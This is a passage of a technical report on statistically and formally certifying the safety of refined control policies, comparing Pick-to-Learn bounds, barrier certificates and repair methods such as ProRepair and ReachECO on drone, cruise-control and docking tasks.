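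For policies, the choice between Pick-to-Learn and fresh tests depends mostly on where the cases come from. Picking 50 cases from 10,000 takes about half a million runs, whereas 20 rounds of fresh tests took at most 60,000 in the earlier example. With a fast simulator, fresh tests are simpler and usually guarantee a lower failure rate. Pick-to-Learn makes more sense when the cases are scarce recordings, such as measured wind gusts, and the developer can't spare any for testing.

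### Counterexamples invented by an optimiser

Most of the refinement methods in this report use an optimiser, such as Bayesian optimisation, to construct counterexamples rather than drawing them from a random sample. The proof then fails in two places. The cases no longer come independently from one distribution, so a new case from ordinary use isn't equally likely to be any one of the $N+1$. Preference also fails, because the optimiser uses all its earlier results to decide where to test next. Deleting a test that the policy had passed might therefore change the cases the optimiser proposes afterwards.

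Suppose a search runs all 10,000 of its tests on steep descents, where a lander often crashes, and after refinement on five of them the lander passes the other 9,995. Putting $k = 5$ into the formula bounds the failure rate at 0.14%. But those passes are evidence only about steep descents. If the search never tried an ordinary landing with a side wind, the lander may still crash in a tenth of them.

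The developer can still use the optimiser, as long as it has no access to the random cases. Pick-to-Learn requires only that the initial policy be independent of those cases, so the developer could refine the policy until the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, and only then draw 10,000 random cases. If the policy passes them all, the simple formula gives a bound of 0.03% on the failure rate.

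If it fails on five, there are several things the developer can do:

- Leave the policy alone and report 0.11%, from the formula for a test with failures.
- Run Pick-to-Learn on the 10,000 cases. If it picks five, the policy is probably better but the bound is 0.14%.
- Fix the failures in any way at all and draw 10,000 new cases. If the policy passes those, the bound is about 0.04%, allowing for two attempts.

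The developer can claim the full benefit of the fix only with a fresh test. The optimiser can also search the simulator for more failures during each retraining step, because the theorem holds for any training method that ignores cases not on the list.

### When use differs from the tests

These bounds apply to the distribution that the test cases came from. If the deployment distribution is different, the true failure rate may be far above the bound. If no case is more than $w$ times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $w$ times the rate in testing, so with $w = 10$, a bound of 0.74% becomes 7.4%. If 5% of real runs involve conditions that the tests never included, such as a worn-out motor, the policy could fail in every one of them. If the 0.74% bound holds for the other 95%, the bound for all runs is about 5.7%.

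The refined policy may also reach states that the old one never did. This doesn't affect the bounds if each case is a starting state with its disturbances, because the developer runs the new policy from there and observes the states it reaches. But if the cases are individual states logged while the old policy was in control, they are no longer the fair sample that the bounds require, because the fix changes which states occur.

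A failure rate is even harder to guarantee against opponents that adapt to the policy. A bound from a thousand ordinary games of Go would have been valid for further games of the same kind, but it would not have applied to games against an attacker trained to beat that version of KataGo.

An inaccurate simulator has a similar effect. Suppose the simulator's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most 0.001 in total variation at each step. By the argument used earlier for small policy changes, the real failure rate over 200 steps could then be as much as 18 percentage points higher than the simulated rate, and running more simulated tests would not reduce that gap.

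### Applications to control

In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, Paccagnan and colleagues apply the method to several control problems, including a drone that must reach a target while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. From 50 simulated wind sequences, the method guaranteed on average a mission success probability of more than 64%, at 99.2% confidence. The comparison method, which first builds a set of models meant to contain the true system, guaranteed 38%. Fifty cases can't support a strong guarantee, since even 50 fresh tests without a failure would guarantee only about 91% at that confidence.

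They also certify a neural network that steers two robots through a narrow gap without a collision. This network is closer to the policies in this report, although it was trained by directly minimising a cost on sampled starting positions. On a simpler task with 128 cases, the average bound on the probability of exceeding a cost limit was 29.4%, while the actual probability was 16.4%. With PAC-Bayes, the bound was 35.3% and the actual probability was 17.9%.

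Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, use the method for a spacecraft landing under uncertain gravity. Their planner controls both the average path and the spread around it in a simplified model of the spacecraft. They run the resulting policy on a fixed set of random cases in a detailed simulator, tighten the planner's constraints to prevent the worst violation, and plan again. With 600 simulated landings, they certified a violation probability of at most 4.9%. The planner on its own underestimated the violation rate by about half, because its simplified model left out part of what happens in the simulator. The certificate accounts for that difference but not for any difference between the simulator and a real landing.

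Reinforcement learning could replace the planner, since the theorem doesn't depend on how the policy learns. Each addition to the list would then require another training run, though a short one may be enough if it starts from the previous network. The policy could also train freely in the simulator between additions, as long as it used newly generated cases.

Kong and colleagues also describe work that uses PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning policies in new environments. These bounds start from a distribution over policies chosen before seeing the data, and they get weaker as training moves away from it. In the version that Paccagnan and colleagues give, the average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds the cost measured on the data by at most

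$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $P$ is the distribution before training, $Q$ the one after it, and KL a measure of how far apart they are. For refinement, $P$ could be centred on the original policy, so a smaller change to it would give a better guarantee. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.0% if nothing changes and 5.4% if the KL term is 50. Even the smaller margin is well above the 0.74% that Pick-to-Learn gives for a list of 50 cases. The guarantee also covers the average over randomly drawn policies, whereas a developer usually deploys just one.

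## When can a fix be proved safe for every state?

When the states are continuous, even 10,000 clean test runs leave infinitely many starting states untested. A proof has to cover those states with finite work, so it needs a limit on how much the outcome can differ between a tested state and an untested one.

### From one tested state to a region

The simplest limit is a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a quantity can change. Let $\rho(s)$ be the robustness value of the run that starts in $s$. A Lipschitz constant $L$ guarantees that, for any two starting states,

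$$|\rho(s)-\rho(s')|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

If the run from $s$ has robustness $m$, the run from $s'$ has robustness at least $m - L\lVert s-s'\rVert$. This bound is not negative when $s'$ is within a distance $m/L$ of $s$, so a single safe run proves that every state in that region is safe.

The same argument gives a minimum distance over which a fix is guaranteed to spread. Suppose $L = 10$, and refinement raises the robustness value at a counterexample from −0.2 to 0.5. Every starting state within 0.05 of the counterexample is then safe, even if untested. $L$ must be the refined policy's constant, because refinement can make a policy more sensitive to small differences. There may be no finite constant if the policy switches abruptly between two actions, or if a patch changes the action inside a small box.

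Suppose we want to cover a cube with sides of length 1. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable (the maximum norm), each test with a margin of 0.5 covers a cube with sides of 0.1. Ten of these fit along each side, so $d$ variables require $10^d$ tests. With four variables, 10,000 tests are enough. With 24 variables, we need $10^{24}$, which would take about 32 billion years at a million runs per second.

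Each of those tests must also have a margin of at least 0.5. A test with a margin of 0.05 covers a cube with sides of only 0.01, and in four dimensions it takes 10,000 of these to fill one of the larger cubes. A refinement that only just fixes its counterexamples is therefore much harder to prove safe than one that leaves a wide margin.

### Why long runs make it worse

Suppose one step of the closed loop can increase the difference between two states by a factor of at most $K$. This factor depends on both the environment and the policy:

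$$K \le K_{\text{state}} + K_{\text{action}}\,K_\pi$$

Here $K_{\text{state}}$ and $K_{\text{action}}$ limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the action, and $K_\pi$ limits how strongly the action depends on the state. After $T$ steps, the difference may grow by a factor of $K^T$, which is about 13,800 if $K = 1.1$ and $T = 100$. When robustness is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $L$ can also be this large. Covering a four-dimensional cube with margins of 0.5 would then take about $3.6\times10^{16}$ tests.

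A small change in the policy can change this bound greatly. If refinement makes the policy slightly more sensitive and $K$ rises to 1.2, the bound on $L$ grows by a further factor of about 6,000. A controller that steers nearby runs towards each other has $K$ below 1 and avoids the problem. But $K$ is a worst case over all states, so one sensitive region is enough to make the bound too loose to be useful for any run.

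### Certificates that look one step ahead

We can avoid this growth by proving something about each step instead of each run. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives every state a number. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, discussed further below, uses three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state.
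- $B(x') \le \lambda B(x)$ at every state $x$ that isn't unsafe, where $x'$ is the next state under the policy and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

A run starts with a value of zero or less. By the third condition, its next value is also zero or less, and so is every value after that. Unsafe states have positive values, so the run never enters one.

The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but they involve at most one step, so the Lipschitz constants don't compound over multiple steps. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* checks the conditions on a grid and requires a safety margin at every grid point. For example, if the quantity in a condition changes by at most 5 per unit of distance and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, a margin of 0.05 at the grid points is enough to cover every state in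 between.

In a random environment there may be no policy that never fails, but a certificate can still bound the probability of failure. Žikelić and colleagues call one such certificate a reach-avoid supermartingale. For example, it could be a function $V$ that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least 100 at every unsafe state. Until a run reaches its goal or a state where $V$ is at least 100, $V$ must fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at each step.

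The average value of $V$ over many runs starts at 1 or less and can only fall. If more than 1% of the runs reached a value of 100, those runs alone would put the average above 1, so at most 1% of runs can ever enter an unsafe state. Because $V$ is never negative, its average can't keep falling by $\varepsilon$ forever, and the expected number of steps before a run reaches its goal or a value of 100 is at most $1/\varepsilon$. At least 99% of runs therefore reach the goal safely. This would rule out the truck that avoided accidents by never arriving. The guarantee holds for every starting state separately, whereas the sampling bounds in the previous section hold only on average over a distribution.

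A common way to find such a function is to train a second neural network as the certificate, look for states that violate the conditions, and train again on those states. If this method doesn't find a valid certificate, the policy may still be safe.

### Proofs for whole boxes of inputs

A grid over 24 variables is impractical for a one-step certificate, just as it is for complete runs. Many verifiers therefore calculate bounds on a network's output for a whole box of inputs. They replace each rectified linear unit with two straight lines, one above its output and one below. If a unit's input $z$ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. At $z=0$ this gives 0.5, although the true output is 0. Such errors can add up until the bounds are too loose for a proof. Splitting the box helps, because the unit outputs exactly 0 when $z$ is between −1 and 0, and exactly $z$ when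 $z$ is between 0 and 1.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, build a repair method called ProRepair on bounds of this kind. Within a region of inputs, they use the bounds to pick the one that looks likely to violate the requirement most. Then they look for a small box of internal features that the later layers provably turn into correct outputs. They train only the early layers, until the features of the faulty input fall inside that box. If the bounds still don't prove the whole region correct, they split it in two along a variable that has a wide range and a strong influence on the output, and repeat the process.

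ProRepair repaired all 36 cases in which a network violated a safety property somewhere in a region, while the best earlier method repaired 8. The earlier method has to check every corner of a region, and a 16-dimensional box has 65,536 corners. A single repair of that size took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory. Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair can handle regions with 18 times as many dimensions.

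Leaving the later layers unchanged may also reduce side effects. In one case study, the network's accuracy fell by nearly 40% when the earlier method changed the last layers, and by 1.5% with ProRepair. But the proof covers only inputs in the listed regions.

The guarantee also covers only single decisions. A proof that a network advises "turn right" throughout a region doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Connecting the two requires knowing which actions keep the next state within a safe set. If a certificate supplies this, a proof about each decision becomes a proof about the closed loop. Otherwise, the repair method has to compute the later consequences of each action itself.

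### Does the loop end?

Even with a perfect verifier, alternating between finding and fixing counterexamples might go on for ever. Cascioli and colleagues prove that it doesn't for their tree-based policies on finite tasks, given unlimited time and memory. They make four assumptions:

- Fuzzing has some chance of producing every possible run.
- Fault analysis finds every fault on a run.
- The repair step can fix any list of faults.
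- The verifier always reaches a correct answer.

A fault is a pair of a state and an action, and a finite task has finitely many such pairs. Because old faults stay on the list, the policy can't return to them. The list also can't rule out every action in a state, because a state counts as safe only if some action there keeps it safe. Under the first three assumptions, the loop therefore eventually fixes every fault with probability one, although the random fuzzing means there is no fixed limit on how long this takes. If the fourth assumption also holds and a safe policy exists for every starting state, the loop ends with a policy that the verifier has proved safe.

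The last condition matters because failure may already be unavoidable from some starting states. A failing run from such a state contains no fault to fix, so the verifier could return the same run repeatedly. Cascioli and colleagues stop the loop when this happens.

A finite task can still have an enormous number of states, such as $10^{20}$ for 20 variables that take ten values each. The verifiers proved the final policy safe on 6 of the 21 task versions in the main results. On another 8, tests found no unsafe starting states, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. Those 8 include all three tasks with continuous states, where the theorems don't apply.

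Neural networks don't fit this argument, because their weights can take infinitely many values. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for some simpler models if the verifier always returns the worst violation. For a linear model on a region with flat sides, the worst violation is at a corner, and there are only finitely many corners, so the loop must end. A similar argument works for a single neuron on a box-shaped region. When the loop does end, the repaired model meets the specification and is at least locally the best such model by the repair's performance measure.

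They also show that the loop can run forever if inputs have no upper limit, even when the verifier always finds the worst violation. In one example, the repair can change only one parameter, $\theta$, of a small network. Any $\theta$ up to 1 is safe for every input. But the performance measure is best when $\theta$ is at least 2, and the network then fails on every input above $\theta - 3$. The repair can always raise $\theta$ just enough to handle the latest counterexample, and the verifier can always find a larger one. If no input could exceed 10, $\theta = 13$ would end the loop.

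Boetius and colleagues could not settle the case of ordinary networks with bounded inputs. The worst violation can be anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so a proof can't rely on counting the region's corners. The example in which repair never ends doesn't apply either, because it needs ever larger inputs.

In their experiments, finding the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds. But each search took longer, so on the two larger sets of networks it was usually faster to accept any counterexample. On an image classifier, it was faster still to start with a quick attack that can't prove anything, and run the verifier only once the attack stopped finding counterexamples.

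### Tracing a failure back to an earlier decision

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* introduces ReachECO, which extends the finite argument to continuous control by restricting policies to those that divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and take a single action throughout each cell. The experiments use Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which can be trained by gradient descent but run as exact Boolean circuits.

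The verifier starts with boxes that together contain all the starting states. For each box, it calculates one box that contains every state the system could be in at the next decision, and another that contains every state it could pass through on the way. These boxes may also include states the system can't reach. If none of them contains an unsafe state, no run reaches one. Once the boxes for one step all lie within those for the step before, further steps can't add new states, and the proof holds for runs of any length.

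When a box does touch an unsafe state, ReachECO must identify which decision to change. It may need to change an earlier decision, as its cruise-control task shows. In this task, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The policy makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can slow the car by at most 100 metres per second squared. Suppose the gap is 10 metres, the car is closing at 40 metres per second, and the policy doesn't brake. At the next decision the gap is 6 metres. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, the gap shrinks to 2.5 metres and then to zero over the next two steps, and the car hits the one in front at a relative speed of 20 metres per second.

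The distance a car needs to stop is its closing speed squared, divided by twice its maximum deceleration. Here that is $40^2/200 = 8$ metres. Braking would have worked with a gap of 10 metres but was too late at 6.

ReachECO starts from the last decision before the collision and searches for a safer action. It finds none, so it goes back one decision and searches for an action after which the car can stay safe for two steps. It finds none there either, so it goes back once more and finds that full braking at 10 metres works. It also records the states from which it has shown a collision is unavoidable, so that later searches can avoid them without following each run to its collision.

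A real search has to handle whole boxes. After one step, a box may spread over several cells where the policy takes different actions, so ReachECO must find a safe action for the first box, then for every box that might follow, and so on. It stores all the safe continuations it finds as a constraint on the repaired policy.

Constraints from different failures can conflict. One may require a car to steer left in a cell where another requires it to steer right, and each cell allows only one action. ReachECO passes all the constraints to a solver, which chooses one action per cell and tries to stay close to the original policy. If no choice satisfies all the constraints, ReachECO tries to avoid the conflict by going back to earlier decisions for some of the constraints.

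It then adds a correction $\Delta_q$ to the original policy $\pi_0$ in each changed cell $q$:

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q$$

The function $g_q$ is 1 inside cell $q$ and 0 everywhere else, so these corrections stop exactly at the edge of the cell, whereas REASSURE's patches fade out just beyond the repaired region. Because the new actions can lead to new states, ReachECO reruns the verifier from the earliest step the change could affect and repairs any new failures it finds.

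The paper proves three things about this procedure. If ReachECO returns a policy, every run of the modelled system from the given starting states avoids unsafe states, either for a fixed number of steps or forever. The procedure always ends, because there are only finitely many combinations of cells and actions and it keeps ruling some of them out. If it tries every possible action and the solver doesn't run out of time, it finds a safe policy whenever one exists that uses the same cells and that the verifier can certify.

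Trying every action is usually too slow, so the experiments use a short list of alternatives. The third guarantee then covers only policies built from the original actions and those on the list. If ReachECO returns "unknown", a safe policy may still exist, and even the original policy may be safe.

ReachECO's verifier checks every box that a run from the given starting states could reach, so no failures in that set go undiscovered. Its fixes therefore don't need to generalise in the way the other methods' fixes do.

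### Comparison with fine-tuning

On the cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired five separately trained policies. They had crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs, and none crashed after the repair. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because each crash reduces it by 2,000 points. The proofs cover about 96% of the states within 100 metres from which an approaching car can still avoid a collision.

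The table compares ReachECO with other repair methods. Some were given a description of the states from which a collision is unavoidable, while others were given only the requirement that the cars must not collide. The last column gives the average change in the policy's output, on a scale where full braking is 1.

| Method | Knows which states are lost | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
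|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, same type of policy | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s (repair only) | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym fine-tuning, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

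Fine-tuning led to a proof of safety in two rows of the table. In both, a verifier found the failing states, and training taught the policy to brake fully there. The training data also included 100,000 safe decisions by the original policy, to limit forgetting. So ordinary fine-tuning can produce a provably safe policy if a verifier finds the failing states and the right action there is already known.

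The paper claims that ReachECO changed behaviour less than this kind of fine-tuning, which is clearly true for policies of the same type. Fine-tuning the ReLU network changed the action in far more states than ReachECO did, but the average change was the same, at 0.036, so many of those changes must have been very small. REASSURE changed behaviour the least, partly because the ReLU network was safer to begin with, but the verifier couldn't process the patched network.

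STLGym did worst. It rewards a policy according to the smallest gap so far in the episode, a form of robustness value. Five fine-tuning runs of 200,000 steps each started from the same network, and 10% of their training episodes began close to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. Tests from such states still found collisions at all ten checkpoints of every run, so there was no point in attempting a safety proof. In some runs, the reward also fell substantially.

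The comparison is imperfect because STLGym worked on a different type of network from ReachECO. The version of ReachECO that had no information about the lost states also had some help, because it considered only full braking as an alternative, which is the right response in this task. With 11 possible actions and starting gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took 163 seconds without recording lost states and 29 seconds when it recorded them. With gaps of up to 100 metres, it would have had to search at least 11 steps ahead, which was infeasible with that many actions.

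### Clean tests and failed proofs

In Car2D, another of ReachECO's tasks, a simulated car has to drive past two obstacles. The car passed 1,000 test runs, which by the rule for sampled tests shows with 95% confidence that it fails at most 0.3% of the time. It still failed verification because the verifier found a possible violation at the third step.

ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired policy passed. Most searches needed to go only one step ahead, but 88 went two steps and seven went three. A repair based only on the next state could have missed those cases. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. The car may really have failed there on rare occasions, or the verifier's boxes may have been so large that they included states the car can't reach. These results don't show which explanation is right, so it would be wrong to count all 39 changes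 as corrected mistakes.

Results were similar on a spacecraft docking task with four state variables, where the verifier had to follow some runs for more than 850 steps. One policy passed all its tests but still needed changes in five cells before the verifier could certify it. Another failed in 24% of test runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The repair may still have affected many runs, because most of the changed cells lie around the docking point, where every successful run has to pass.

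Knowing which states a run can reach also kept the patches small. A simpler method would change every cell where a single step could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. For that policy, it would have needed at least 120,000 extra circuit elements, while ReachECO needed about 6,400.

### Repairing the proof when a new obstacle appears

When a new obstacle invalidates a certificate, retraining both the policy and the certificate is slow. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* leaves both unchanged outside a box around the obstacle and repairs only what lies inside.

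The method first looks for a new certificate without changing the policy. It reuses all but the last layer of an existing certificate network, so the new certificate is a weighted sum of known features. The three conditions are then linear in the weights, and a solver can either find weights that satisfy them or show that there are none. If there are none, the method adjusts the policy as well. If that also fails, it retrains the policy and certificate inside the box.

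Two valid certificates don't always combine into one, because a run could leave the old region with a safe value and enter the new one at a state whose value is positive. The method therefore also checks steps that cross the border in either direction. Most of an old proof can then be reused after a local change, which could also help with refinement.

The method restored the safety proof for all five new obstacles in each of four small control tasks. Restoring it took 50 to 932 seconds for the first obstacle and mostly 11 to 86 seconds for later ones. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's, although some loss may be unavoidable when there is more to steer around.

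The paper reports an average speed-up of 17.3 times over full retraining, but this average covers only three cases, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. In all the others, full retraining did not finish within its two-hour limit. In two tasks, the first two repair steps failed when the box was 40% smaller than the default, and local retraining was needed when it was 40% larger.

### What a proof leaves open

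All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the system. In the cruise-control model, the other car never changes speed, and the brakes are about ten times as strong as those of an ordinary car. At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, the modelled car stops in 8 metres, while a car that can brake at only 8 metres per second squared needs 100 metres. Even if the brakes were only 20% weaker than in the model, the stopping distance would be 10 metres, and a car proved safe with a gap of 9 metres would crash. A developer can have the verifier allow for a range of braking strengths, but the boxes then grow faster and the proof becomes harder.

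The specification may also leave out something important. The cruise-control proof only rules out collisions, so a policy that stopped the car permanently could pass. In the docking task, the proof doesn't cover what happens after the spacecraft comes within 0.35 metres of the docking point in each direction at a permitted speed, because the verifier stops following the run there.

A proof also doesn't cover starting states outside the certified set. One of the docking policies was certified without any repair, but it failed in 4.4% of 1,000 test runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock. Most of that circle lies outside the certified region.

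Any later change to the policy, including another round of refinement, can invalidate the proof. The verifier can restart from the first step that a local patch affects, but it usually has to start from the beginning after fine-tuning.

The largest obstacle is still the number of dimensions. The cruise-control task has two state variables, and the car and the spacecraft have four each. The ReachECO paper identifies higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge. ProRepair can handle more variables, but its proofs don't cover what happens after a decision. For a language model that talks to people and uses tools, there isn't even a reliable model of how a user will respond, which a closed-loop proof of this kind would need.
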